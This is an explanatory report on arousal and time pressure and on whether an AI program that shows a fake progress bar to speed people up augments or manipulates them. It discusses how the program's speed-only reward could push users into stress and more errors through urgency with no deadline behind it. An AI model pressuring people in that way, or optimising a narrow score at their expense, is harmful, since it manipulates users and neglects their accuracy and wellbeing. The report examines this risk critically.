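# Arousal, time pressure and AI: when does regulating a person's state augment them, and when does it manipulate them?

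## The question and the terms it needs

A person solves arithmetic problems on a screen. For each one, she subtracts one two-digit number from another and says whether a given one-digit number divides the result. A program decides whether to show a progress bar above each problem, based on how quickly she has been answering. The bar fills one step a second and starts again after five seconds. Nothing happens to her if it fills before she answers, but people tend to race it anyway.

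Xu and Zhang (2023) built a system of this kind and tried it on university students. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, they describe it as augmenting human cognition. A critic could say that it rushes people with a deadline that does not exist. If the bar makes her faster, has the program augmented her or manipulated her?

The same question applies to a small group of devices that act on a person's state to improve their performance. Xu and Zhang list several, including glasses that read brain signals and vibrate when the wearer's attention drops, and an on-screen clock whose altered ticking rate made people work more productively without their realising it.

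### Arousal

Arousal is how activated a person's body and brain are, from drowsiness to high stress. Psychologists care about it because it seems to affect performance. The usual claim is that people do best at a middle level and worse above or below it, a curve called an inverted U.

It is an open question whether arousal is a single thing. Sabat, de Dampierre and Tallon-Baudry (2025), in *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses reconciles opposing views*, quote two standard textbooks that disagree. One treats arousal as a global state, while the other rejects that idea and splits it into several processes. They sorted the abstracts of 49,525 articles by vocabulary and got seven clusters, including arousal in cognition, emotion, sleep and sex. They then pooled 221 brain-imaging studies and found that most of these varieties activated the same small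 region of the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded inward behind the temple. That region also showed up more often in studies of arousal than in randomly drawn studies of other things, though the difference was clear only on the left side of the brain and marginal on the right. This is decent evidence that the varieties of arousal share a common core, but it falls well short of showing that arousal is a single quantity that a machine could measure or adjust.

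Researchers estimate arousal indirectly, from pupil size, heart rate, brain signals or skin conductance, or by asking people how they feel. Sabat and colleagues point out that the bodily measures sometimes correlate only weakly with each other or with what people report. Part of the reason may be that the measures reflect different parts of the nervous system. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (Wang, Baird and colleagues, 2018) explains that heart rate commonly serves as an index of the parasympathetic system, which calms the body, and skin conductance as an index of the sympathetic system, which readies it for action. The pupil also shrinks in bright light, whatever the person's state. An estimate of arousal from a single sensor is therefore uncertain, though it may still be good.

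The progress-bar program receives response times but no data about the body, and it neither measures nor estimates arousal. Its designers suggest that it might help by raising and lowering arousal, which is plausible.

### Real deadlines and mere displays

Time pressure is the felt need to act faster. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, distinguishes it from time constraints, which are the deadlines themselves. *How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control* similarly defines time pressure as the strain that comes from perceiving that there is too little time for the task. By that definition, a person can be under time pressure with an hour to spare, or under none when she is about to miss a deadline she has forgotten.

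In practice, how much time people have and how pressed they feel can vary separately. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?* (Plonski, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 226 American adults planned and traced routes on maps of places they probably did not know. Some had 25 minutes for the whole task and others had 35. Each map was also randomly labelled "not urgent" or "urgent, hurry up!!!", and the urgent maps carried a red timer counting up in tenths of a second. The label set no deadline for the map, but people rated their stress 8.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when a map was urgent, and they spent about 12 per cent less time planning before they began to draw. Their routes on urgent maps were no longer than those on the other maps. Having ten minutes less for the whole task did not detectably raise the time pressure that people reported afterwards.

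That last result deserves some caution because every participant saw both kinds of label but only one time limit, and comparing different people is a less sensitive test than comparing a person with herself. Someone given 25 minutes also had no experience of 35 to compare it with. And because the urgent label always appeared with the red timer, the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the evidence is solid enough that an urgent display with no deadline behind it changed how people felt and what they did.

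Xu and Zhang's participants said much the same in interviews. They knew that the progress bar carried no penalty but tried to beat it anyway, and said that this made them both faster and more stressed. A display can also hurt performance. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reviews studies of decision-making, some of which found that people perform worse when they merely perceive time pressure, even if nobody has cut their time. One suggested reason is that worrying uses up working memory, though researchers dispute this.

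### Why faster is not always better

People are usually less accurate when they answer faster. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the finding in choice tasks to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants show the same pattern.

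The standard explanation is that a person making a simple choice gathers noisy evidence bit by bit and answers once she has enough. If she waits for a lot of evidence, the noise has time to average out, so she is slow but usually right. If she waits for less, she answers sooner, but a short run of misleading evidence is more likely to lead her to the wrong answer.

A person can therefore get faster in two ways. She might take in evidence more quickly, perhaps because she is more alert, which would be a real gain, or she might settle for less evidence. Response time alone does not distinguish the two, so a finding that the bar makes her faster is incomplete without a count of her errors. People also trade speed against accuracy differently from one another, often without deliberating about it. Neither measure alone is therefore a safe guide to ability, as *Quantifying the benefits of using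 decision models* points out about behavioural research in general.

### A program that learns when to apply pressure

A closed loop is a system that measures something, acts on it, measures the result and adjusts what it does next. Thermostats are closed loops, and so are the vibrating glasses, which follow a fixed rule of buzzing when attention drops. Xu and Zhang think rules like this are short-sighted, because a buzz that briefly restores attention may distract the wearer over a whole session.

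They wanted a program that would find a better rule for itself, and for that they used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever raises the reward over time. The program in the progress-bar system, the regulating agent, has only two actions, bar or no bar. Its reward for each sum is a fixed baseline time minus the time the person took, so a faster answer earns more, and at the end of the session it receives a further reward that depends on how far the average time has fallen. (It did this learning on a simulated person, before any student in the trial sat down.)

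The task score is the quantity that such a system optimizes, which here is response time. The reward includes no term for stress or accuracy. Xu and Zhang dealt with accuracy by telling participants to put it first and paying them accordingly.

### Influencing a choice and influencing a state

Most writing on manipulation is about choices. In the running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or exaggerate the advantages of his option, and any of these tactics succeeds if she does what he wants. Arguments about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents options, are also about choices. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level hopes customers will pick it.

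The woman at the screen has already agreed to do the sums and presumably wants to do them well. The bar changes the state in which she works: how alert, hurried and anxious she is. Strong coffee or a coach shouting on the last lap does the same sort of thing. The bar gives her no reason to answer "true" rather than "false", and the program earns the same reward for either.

This distinction matters because an account of manipulation that fits Irving may not fit the program at all. But the distinction isn't sharp, partly because a person's state affects their choices. Another of Irving's tactics is to put Tonya into an emotional state that makes his option seem more appropriate than it is, and a shop that runs a countdown next to the "buy" button uses urgency in the same way.

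How much evidence to gather before answering is also a kind of choice, even if she never thinks about it, and the bar may well influence that choice. So a purist could say that the program repeatedly influences a small decision. That seems right, but the decision is about how she carries out an aim she already has, and influencing that is different from replacing the aim with someone else's.

### Augmentation and manipulation

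As a working definition, augmentation means raising a person's ability to do what she herself is trying to do. Xu and Zhang use the word more loosely, for an improvement in measured performance, which in their experiment means shorter response times. The two often coincide, but they differ when the person is aiming for something other than a better score. For example, someone practising sums to understand division gains little from answering half a second sooner.

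As a working definition, manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force. Philosophers dispute what sets it apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. Many philosophers would also object to the word "wrongful", because it settles by definition whether manipulation is always wrong, which they would rather settle by argument. This report keeps the word because people who accuse a system of manipulating its users nearly always mean that it wrongs them.

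Under these definitions, one system can both augment and manipulate a person. Manipulation sometimes benefits its target, so a program could raise someone's ability by wrongful means. Proof that she got faster, or even better, would not by itself show that the program hadn't manipulated her.

### Why time pressure is a useful test

Time pressure is a good case to argue over partly because nearly everyone has worked against a clock. A filling progress bar is also mild compared with a drug or a threat, so strong feelings about extreme cases are less likely to distract from the details. But because the laboratory case is mild, a verdict on it may not apply to a warehouse worker whose pay depends on beating the bar.

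This kind of influence is often visible. Much of the worry about manipulative technology concerns influences that people do not notice, but the bar sits directly above the sum. Anyone who objects to the bar must therefore object to something other than a hidden signal, perhaps to its unexplained purpose. Yet part of the bar's effect does not depend on reasoning. The participants knew they had no reason to treat five seconds as a limit, but they hurried to beat it anyway.

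The same bar can help or harm. One of Xu and Zhang's participants said that it motivated him to answer faster and also made him more anxious. Because time pressure can have both effects, people can defend its use, but they can't easily call it augmentation.

People tend to take one of three views of such a system. Some hold that it augments her, because it helps her do better at a task she has taken on and wants to do well. Others hold that it manipulates her, because it makes her work faster by creating urgency that her situation doesn't justify. Still others think the label matters less than her autonomy, meaning whether she still governs her thought and action by reasons she accepts as her own.

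## What Yerkes and Dodson found, and what later studies show about arousal

Xu and Zhang suggest that their progress bar may work by raising and lowering arousal, an explanation that relies on the inverted-U curve. Psychologists usually call this curve the Yerkes–Dodson law, after an experiment on mice that Yerkes and Dodson reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908). But the experiment did not measure arousal, and the curve in today's textbooks is not quite what they found.

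### Forty mice and two passages

Yerkes and Dodson wanted to know whether a stronger punishment makes an animal learn faster. They used dancing mice, a strain that tends to run in circles. Each mouse went from a nest-box into a small chamber with two passages, one lined with white card and the other with black. The white passage led back to the nest. If the mouse started into the black one, an experimenter pressed a key to send a shock through wires in the floor. The experimenters kept swapping the cards between left and right, so the mouse had to choose by brightness.

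Each of the forty mice took ten tests every morning until it went three mornings in a row without a mistake. Its score was the number of tests it took before those three mornings, so a lower score meant faster learning. The experimenters varied the strength of the shock, and they made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the two passages differed in brightness.

Yerkes and Dodson expected mice to learn faster as the shock got stronger, up to the point where it seriously injured them. But the first set of mice, which had a choice of medium difficulty, learned fastest at the middle strength. With shocks of about 125 units, which a mouse could barely feel, only one mouse in four had learned after twenty days, and the experimenters gave up. With about 300 units, the mice needed 80 tests on average. They learned more slowly than that with about 500 units, which the experimenters themselves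 found decidedly disagreeable.

For the second set they made the choice easy, to save time. The mice generally learned faster as the shock got stronger, and fastest at 420 units, the strongest shock in that set. That seemed to contradict the first result. Yerkes and Dodson guessed that the difficulty of the choice explained the difference, so they made it very hard for a third set, and the mice learned fastest at a fairly mild 195 units.

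| Choice | Shock strengths tried (units) | Mice at each strength | Fastest learning at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | five, from 135 to 420 | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | about 125, 300 and 500 | 4 | about 300 |
| Hard | four, from 135 upwards | 2 | 195 |

The groups were tiny, and the results are less tidy than they look in the table. On the easy choice, learning slowed slightly at 375 units, then sped up again at 420. Yerkes and Dodson attributed this to the small number of mice and thought that testing ten at each strength would have removed the irregularity. They stopped at 420 to avoid injuring the animals, although the strong shock in the first set turned out, when they could measure it, to have been even stronger. They therefore called their conclusion about the easy choice tentative, and these data don't show whether learning would have slowed above 420.

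The best shock for the medium choice is uncertain too, because Yerkes and Dodson tried only three strengths. They acknowledged this, but their experience with more than two hundred other mice made them doubt that another strength would do much better. Even so, across the three sets, the best shock got weaker as the choice got harder.

They also remarked in passing that strongly shocked mice chose as quickly as weakly shocked ones but with less care. The paper gives no choice times to support this. If they were right, anyone who timed the mice but ignored their mistakes would have missed the difference, and Xu and Zhang's program would miss such a difference for the same reason.

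### How a finding about difficulty became a curve about arousal

Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, points out that the 1908 experiment measured neither arousal nor performance in the usual sense. It varied the strength of a shock, which probably affects how aroused a mouse is but also affects how much the mouse has to lose by going the wrong way. Yerkes and Dodson themselves explained that the weakest shock failed because it did not give the mice enough reason to avoid the black passage. Those mice had little motive to choose correctly, unlike a drowsy person who wants to be right.

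Also, the score measured how long a mouse took to learn a habit, whereas the woman at the screen already knows how to subtract. The shape of the curve depends partly on how one defines learning speed. Nieuwenhuis cites a reanalysis in which a different definition turned the curve for the hard choice into a straight line.

The finding about difficulty has held up better. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) report in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* that Yerkes and Dodson each replicated it separately. About fifty years after the original paper, Broadhurst tested it on rats that had to escape from under water by telling two visual signals apart. The rats learned quickly under the greatest stress when the signals were easy to distinguish, but did best under moderate stress when the signals were hard to distinguish.

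In the 1950s, however, the prominent psychologists Harold Schlosberg, Donald Hebb and Elizabeth Duffy each asserted a simpler relationship, in which performance rises and then falls as arousal increases. According to Diamond and colleagues, none of them cited Yerkes and Dodson. Hebb wrote that there seemed to be no doubt that performance must fall to a low level at high arousal. His graph had no separate line for easy tasks, and it had arousal on the horizontal axis, where earlier psychologists had put drive or motivation. Arousal had become a popular idea because physiologists had recently described a network in the brainstem that regulates it.

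Later researchers attached Yerkes and Dodson's names to the newer curve. Diamond and colleagues date this to the 1960s, while Nieuwenhuis dates it to the 1950s and thinks "Hebb's curve" would be a better name. The University of Amsterdam's *Peak performance* (2024), a press release about research discussed below, still mistakenly credits Yerkes and Dodson with the claim that humans and other animals perform best when moderately aroused.

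Hebb's curve has a single best level of arousal, so an engineer who relied on it could build a machine that finds that level and uses it for every task. In the original finding, the best level depends on the task, so the machine would have to adjust to each one. For an easy enough task, more arousal may be better across the whole range that anyone is willing to test.

Diamond and colleagues prefer the original, partly because people often form vivid and lasting memories of shocking events, such as hearing that a president has been assassinated. That should not happen if strong emotion always impairs the mind, so it is a good argument against a universal decline at high arousal. It is weaker evidence about doing sums, because forming a memory is a different task from answering quickly.

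The original version also has a weakness, because "difficult" is hard to define. Diamond and colleagues concede that difficulty is subjective. If researchers call a task difficult because people do badly at it under stress, the law becomes true by definition. They could instead measure difficulty by counting the things a task requires someone to attend to, since stress seems to narrow attention. This idea goes back to a 1959 paper by J. A. Easterbrook.

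### The inverted U in human decisions

The inverted U is a law in many textbooks, but it had surprisingly little support in people. *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance*, by Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2024), calls the human evidence "mixed at best". For example, *Behavioural and neural signatures of perceptual decision-making are modulated by pupil-linked arousal* describes an experiment in which 80 people watched moving dots and reported when some of the dots started to move together. Their performance varied with the size of their pupils just beforehand, but the relationship was neither linear nor U-shaped.

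Nieuwenhuis suggests why the evidence might be mixed even if the law is true. People in a psychology laboratory are seldom very drowsy or very stressed, so an experiment may capture only one side of the curve. This is plausible, but it could also be used to excuse any experiment that fails to find an inverted U. Researchers can address this by collecting a lot of data from each person, over long enough for their arousal to vary.

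Beerendonk and colleagues (2024) had each participant complete around 3,500 trials over several hours, spread across six tasks. In some tasks, participants said whether a faint sight or sound was present in background noise. In others, they said which of two signals it was. The researchers adjusted the strength of the signal until people were right 75 per cent of the time. They measured pupil size just before each trial, sorted the trials into 20 equal groups from smallest pupil to largest, and calculated how well people did in each group.

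The researchers measured accuracy as sensitivity, or d′. In a detection task, d′ compares how often a person reports a signal when it is present with how often she reports one when it is absent. Saying "yes" more often raises both rates, so it does not by itself increase d′. Sensitivity was highest when the pupil was medium-sized. This inverted U appeared in both detection and discrimination tasks, with both sights and sounds, and largely remained after the researchers controlled for time spent on the task.

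People also answered fastest at medium pupil sizes. Since they were both faster and more sensitive, they were not just trading accuracy for speed.

Pupil size is an awkward measure of arousal in a visual task, because it affects how much light reaches the eye and so might affect what a person sees. *How arousal shapes performance* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the same university, reports that pupil size in itself did not affect decisions about sounds. The inverted U is therefore more convincing for sounds than for the visual task.

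### A circuit that could produce the curve

Beerendonk and colleagues (2024) also built a computer model of how a brain circuit might produce an inverted U. Its core is two groups of neurons that each gather evidence for one answer, such as "present" or "absent". The groups suppress each other through a third, and whichever of the two first fires fast enough determines the model's answer.

Arousal affects this contest through two other kinds of cell, SST and VIP cells, named after the proteins biologists use to identify them. SST cells inhibit the neurons that gather evidence, and VIP cells inhibit the SST cells. The arousal signal excites both.

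At low arousal, the SST cells keep the evidence-gathering neurons slightly suppressed, so they respond weakly to what the person sees or hears, and the model makes more mistakes. As arousal rises, the VIP cells fire more and suppress the SST cells, so the evidence-gathering neurons become more responsive and the model does better. Performance peaks when the VIP cells reach their maximum firing rate. Beyond that point, more arousal still excites the SST cells, but the VIP cells can't suppress them any further. The SST cells start to suppress the evidence-gathering neurons again, and performance falls.

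One can follow this in the equations that Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2025) give in *Adaptive arousal regulation*, which extends the same model. Call the arousal signal a. In the ordinary case, without any drug, firing rates in spikes per second are:

VIP = 50 × (0.1a + 0.37), up to a maximum of 20

SST = 20 × [2 × (0.1a + 0.37) − 0.1 × VIP] + 32

As a rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the firing rate of VIP cells rises from 19.5 to its maximum of 20, and that of SST cells falls from 8.6 to 8.0. When a is 0.4, VIP cells still fire at 20, but SST cells are back up to 8.4. The evidence-gathering neurons are therefore least suppressed when a is 0.3, and performance declines on either side.

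The model shows that a simple circuit can produce the curve, but not that the brain uses that circuit. Its designers call it tentative, and testing it properly would require switching these cells on and off in animals. *Baseline activity of V1 interneurons connects pupil-linked arousal to engaged behavioral state*, a conference abstract, provides some indirect support. In 11 mice, the activity of inhibitory cells in the visual cortex statistically accounted for part of the link between pupil size and engagement with a task.

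Nieuwenhuis's more basic objection is that the model always peaks at the same level of arousal. If Yerkes and Dodson were right, the peak should come at a higher level for easy tasks than for hard ones. It does in a rival model, described by Sörensen and colleagues (2022) in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*. To simulate arousal, they turned the responsiveness of all the units in an image-recognising artificial neural network up or down. The network performed best at a higher setting for easy images than for hard ones.

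It is less clear whether people behave like this. In *Tracing pupils and performance*, a conference abstract from the University of Amsterdam, 60 people distinguished sounds in an easy and a hard version of a task, and were right about 90 and 70 per cent of the time respectively. Overall, performance followed an inverted U as arousal rose, but there was no evidence that difficulty moved the peak. This is some evidence against treating the 1908 finding as a law of human performance. But the arousal of a person sitting in a quiet room naturally varies over a much narrower range than electric shocks produce, so the experiment could have missed a shift.

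In the same experiment, the inverted U got stronger when the researchers removed the slowest changes in pupil size, those that take more than 100 seconds to complete a cycle, and disappeared when they looked at only those slow changes. So the curve may describe how people vary from moment to moment better than how they drift over a session.

Studies of mice suggest that the best level of arousal also varies between individuals. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, trained 13 mice to lick one of two spouts depending on what they heard or saw. They used a statistical model to sort each session into periods when the mouse followed the signal, favoured one side or ignored the task. Nearly every mouse was most likely to follow the signal when its pupil was medium-sized. But the best size differed from mouse to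 mouse, and it was smaller for mice working with sounds than with images, although the lighting was the same.

Hulsey and colleagues also found that arousal was steadier during the good spells. Pupil size varied less from trial to trial, and this variability tended to fall before a good spell began. This is only a correlation, but it raises a concern about any program that switches pressure on and off. Such a program could bring someone's average arousal closer to the best level while making it less steady.

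### What happened when a drug raised everyone's arousal

This leaves open what happens when something raises a person's arousal and keeps it high. Beerendonk and colleagues (2025) describe two possibilities. Performance might depend on the absolute level of arousal, with one fixed curve for all circumstances. Someone who starts near the peak and whose arousal then rises a good deal would end up past it, where any further increase makes her perform worse. Or performance might depend on arousal relative to what is normal for her at the time. The curve would then shift with her, and she would again perform best near the middle of her new range.

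To find out which, they gave drugs to 28 men aged 18 to 30. Each man came in for three full days, at least a week apart. On one day he took atomoxetine, which increases the amount of noradrenaline and dopamine available in the brain. On another he took donepezil, which does the same for acetylcholine, and on the remaining day he took a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew what was taken on which day. Each day, the men did four visual tasks that involved spotting a faint striped patch in flickering noise or saying which way it tilted. They completed 177,460 trials in total, an average of more than 6,000 each.

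Donepezil had no detectable effect on arousal. Atomoxetine raised heart rate and blood pressure and enlarged the pupil by about 13 per cent. The *Supporting Information* to *Adaptive arousal regulation* gives the average pupil size as 3.44 on placebo and 3.90 on atomoxetine, in arbitrary units.

The men's results on atomoxetine formed another inverted U, of much the same shape as on placebo but further to the right. The absolute view predicts that they would have done steadily worse as their pupils widened. The researchers compared how well a curve and a straight line fitted the data, using a score that penalises the curve for its extra term, and treated a difference of more than 10 as good evidence. For sensitivity, the curve scored better by 23 points on placebo and by 37 on atomoxetine.

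Atomoxetine did not change the men's average sensitivity on the detection tasks and improved it somewhat on the tilt tasks, mostly on one in which an arrow-like cue showed them where to look. The researchers suspect that the men had been slightly under-aroused on placebo, which would not be surprising on the afternoon of a long day of testing. Atomoxetine had no detectable effect on their average response times.

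This is good evidence against the simplest version of the absolute view, but there are two reasons for caution. First, when the researchers analysed the placebo data from the tilt tasks separately, neither a curve nor a straight line described sensitivity well, so the baseline for comparison is weaker in those tasks than in the pooled data. Second, a drug that widened the pupil without making the brain any more alert would also move the curve to the right. The rise in heart rate and blood pressure does not rule this out, because those are also measures of the body. The better performance on the tilt tasks suggests that atomoxetine affected the brain, but it does not establish that the brain's arousal increased as much as pupil size did.

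The original circuit model could not reproduce the result. When the researchers simulated atomoxetine as a simple increase in arousal, the curve flattened into a line. They restored the inverted U by adding a brain region they call X, which might be part of the prefrontal cortex. In the revised model, atomoxetine excites X, and X inhibits both the VIP and the SST cells, so the VIP cells need more arousal to reach their maximum.

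In the published equations, a low dose moves the peak from 0.3 to 0.9 while raising arousal by only 0.1. The revised model therefore explains how a peak could move, but not why it should end up near the person's new average, which is the more interesting part of the finding.

### Why a moving peak is a problem for a machine

A headset could track the wearer's pupils and regulate her arousal to keep them at the size at which she works best. If that optimum is relative rather than absolute, the headset can't rely on measuring it once, because yesterday's best size may be wrong today. In the atomoxetine experiment, a pupil size of 3.44 was average on a placebo day but low on an atomoxetine day. A headset set to 3.44 would have worked to calm the men on the atomoxetine day, when they did best at a higher level.

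If a machine raises someone's arousal and holds it there, her performance curve might shift to centre on the new level, though nobody seems to have tested this. Whatever she gained by moving towards the old peak could then fade, and a machine that had learned that pressure helps might apply more. How realistic this worry is depends on how fast people adapt, which Beerendonk and colleagues (2025) say is unknown because their participants had hours to settle into each state. If adaptation takes hours, the shift is not a concern for a program that runs for ten minutes.

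Even if the optimum is relative, some levels of arousal are worse than others. Beerendonk and colleagues (2025) accept that very drowsy and very agitated animals and people tend to perform poorly, whatever level they are used to. They think performance can follow a small curve within each state and also differ more widely between states. A system could therefore still do some good by keeping people away from the extremes, even if it could not locate the exact peak.

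Xu and Zhang's program avoids part of the problem because it has no target level of arousal and can react whenever someone slows down. But if performance follows an inverted U as arousal rises, a person may be slow because she is drowsy, in which case pressure might help, or because she is overwhelmed, in which case it might make things worse. Response times alone don't distinguish the two cases. A pupil sensor would help only if the program also had a baseline for her from that day.

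The larger difficulty is that most of this evidence comes from observing arousal as it rose and fell by itself. People do better when they happen to be moderately aroused, but moving them to that level might not help, because being absorbed in a task might produce both the medium pupil size and the good performance. The atomoxetine experiment did intervene, but every man got the same dose whatever his state, with no attempt to bring each to his own best level. The men also weren't asked to change their own arousal, as people are in neurofeedback.

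In the University of Amsterdam press release, Simon van Gaal, the senior researcher on both studies, says that understanding arousal could help to enhance performance in education and in high-stakes jobs. It might, but deciding whether a striped patch tilts left or right is much simpler than most of what people do in either setting. Even mental subtraction requires holding numbers in mind and carrying out several steps, and Nieuwenhuis notes that the circuit model would need substantial changes to handle more complex tasks.

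The drug study provides no direct evidence about time pressure either, because the men always had 1.4 seconds to answer. They were probably under some pressure throughout. To place the progress bar on the inverted U, someone would have to vary the pressure while measuring arousal, speed and errors.

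## Why the same time pressure helps one person and harms another

Time pressure can raise a person's arousal and change how she does the task. She may decide on less evidence, attend to fewer things or start worrying about the clock. Some of these changes could help her, and people probably differ in how strongly they react. A simple model of decision-making shows how the same progress bar could improve one person's answers and worsen another's.

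### Two people who both get faster

The drift-diffusion model is a standard mathematical form of the idea that people gather noisy evidence until they have enough. In the model, a marker starts at zero when a question appears. Evidence for the right answer moves it up, and evidence for the wrong answer moves it down. The person answers correctly if the marker reaches +a first, and wrongly if it reaches −a first. The marker climbs by v per second on average, but noise makes it wander, so it sometimes reaches −a first.

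The threshold, a, is how much evidence she wants before she decides. The drift rate, v, is how much useful evidence she takes in per second. As *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* explains, it depends on both how clear the information is and how efficiently the person processes it.

If the noise has a strength of 1, two formulas describe her performance:

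share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power of x, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The decision time leaves out the time she needs to read the question and press a key.

Suppose two people start with a threshold of a = 1 and a drift rate of v = 1. Each is right 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent, of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. When a progress bar appears, both lower their threshold to 0.9. The first person also concentrates better, so her drift rate rises to 1.3, while the second worries about the bar and her drift rate falls to 0.7. The table adds a third case, in which only the threshold changes.

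| | a | v | Correct | Mean decision time | Correct answers per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.16 |
| Pressure, concentrates better | 0.9 | 1.3 | 91% | 0.57 s | 1.60 |
| Pressure, worries | 0.9 | 0.7 | 78% | 0.72 s | 1.09 |
| Pressure, same drift rate | 0.9 | 1 | 86% | 0.64 s | 1.33 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Both people got faster, but only the first got better. A reward based only on speed would not reflect that difference.

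The worrier's extra speed does not make up for her lost accuracy, because she now gives fewer correct answers per second than before. Including the time for reading and pressing keys would make her loss larger. The person whose drift rate stays the same also makes more mistakes, but she gives more correct answers per second, so she benefits at least by this measure.

In this model, accuracy depends only on the threshold multiplied by the drift rate (a × v). Someone who lowers her threshold by 10 per cent therefore needs a drift rate about 11 per cent higher to stay as accurate. Her response times can't reliably show whether she has achieved this. With the threshold at 0.9, the worrier would not become slower than she was without the bar until her drift rate fell below about 0.49, and by then she would be right only 71 per cent of the time.

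The lower threshold is the safer assumption in this example. *Are you confident enough to act?* compares eight versions of the model on data from people told to emphasise either speed or accuracy. The best-fitting version had a different threshold for each instruction but the same drift rate. According to that paper, researchers mostly see changes in drift rate among people new to a task.

But an instruction to be quick may not excite or frighten people much, so stronger pressure could still affect the drift rate. Motivation can do more than lower the threshold. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* reports that people became both faster and more accurate when they could earn a reward, and a lower threshold alone can't improve both.

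### Attending to less

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues that a person or animal uses. A cue is any piece of information that could guide behaviour. As Diamond and colleagues explain the theory, this helps on a task that requires few cues, because the cues people stop using are irrelevant, but on a task that requires many, people miss relevant cues and their performance deteriorates.

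In the model, narrower attention would raise the drift rate when it removes distractions and lower it when it removes useful information. Easterbrook's theory is mainly about differences between tasks, and it fits the finding that Yerkes and Dodson's mice learned a hard choice best with a mild shock. It might also explain some differences between people, though this is speculative. Narrower attention could help someone who keeps glancing at her phone to ignore it, but it could make someone who is already absorbed in a sum lose track of the number she was about to divide.

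### Worry and working memory

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they need at the moment, such as the result of a subtraction. If worries about failing take up part of that store, less is left for the task. Psychologists use this idea to explain choking under pressure, which means doing worse than one's skill would suggest when doing well matters most.

The main experiments on choking in maths used the same kind of problem as Xu and Zhang's progress-bar system, such as judging whether 34 minus 18 is divisible by 4. In *When High-Powered People Fail*, Beilock and Carr (2005) compared people with more and less working memory on these problems. Under low pressure, people with more working memory did better. When poor performance had financial and social consequences, their scores fell to the level of people with less working memory, whose scores did not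 drop. Pressure harmed performance only on the problems that demanded the most working memory.

Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, tried to find out why. They randomly assigned 92 students to low or high pressure and, after certain problems, asked them to write down how they had reached their answer. One method is to subtract the second number from the first and check whether the result divides exactly by the third. A shortcut is to notice that all three numbers are even and guess that it does. The shortcut gives the right answer for 34, 18 and 4, but the wrong one for 52, 16 and 8, because 52 minus 16 is 36, which does not divide exactly by 8.

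Under low pressure, students with more working memory were more likely than others to do the full calculation, and they were more accurate. Under high pressure they switched to shortcuts, and their accuracy fell. Students with less working memory relied on shortcuts under both conditions, so worry had less to disrupt. Their accuracy may also have had less room to fall, since guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

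*Choking under pressure and working memory capacity* (Gimmig, Huguet and colleagues, 2006) also found that only people with high working memory choked on a reasoning test, and attributed this to their anxiety. Sattizahn and colleagues later tested 85 adults and also measured how well they controlled their attention. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, the people who choked had high working memory but poor control of their attention. High working memory therefore does not always lead to choking.

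The pattern is less consistent in children. *Stress, Time Pressure, Strategy Selection and Math Anxiety in Mathematics* (Caviola, Carey and colleagues, 2017) reviews a study by Wang and Shah in which 53 schoolchildren did addition problems with or without a video camera that seemed to be recording them for evaluation. Under pressure, children with more working memory made more mistakes on ordinary sums that involved carrying a digit, while those with less working memory did worse on trickier sums that they could solve only by full calculation.

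These studies are reasonably good evidence that high stakes harm some people more than others. However, the pressure came from money, other people or evaluation, and none of the experimenters shortened the time. Caviola and colleagues add that the social scenarios may affect each participant differently, and that nobody measured how much pressure the scenarios created. A progress bar with no penalty might worry people much less.

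Time pressure can also change people's methods simply by making slow ones impractical. The results depend on what people switch to. Caviola and colleagues describe experiments in which university students had only a second or two to look at equations such as a + b + c = d + __. Some fell back on methods that children use, such as adding up all the numbers. But in an experiment by Campbell and Austin, a deadline of 0.75 seconds led adults to answer larger additions from memory more often, instead of working them out in steps. Under that deadline, remembering was faster and more accurate.

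### What time limits do on average

Even a generous time limit can do harm. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, by Corentin Gonthier, describes an experiment in which 295 French university students solved 18 problems from Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Gonthier randomly assigned each student no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Earlier data had shown that 20 minutes was enough for nearly everyone.

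| Time limit | Correct answers out of 18 | Seconds per problem | Confidence (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.5 | 39.8 | 63 |
| 20 minutes | 9.2 | 33.9 | 56 |
| 10 minutes | 8.5 | 27.7 | 52 |

The students with 20 minutes finished, on average, with about half their time left. They hurried from the start, spending 21 seconds on the first problem, compared with 30 seconds for students without a limit. The 99 students in the group left a total of only four problems unreached, so running out of time explains almost none of their lower score. Students with 10 minutes were less accurate still, but the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

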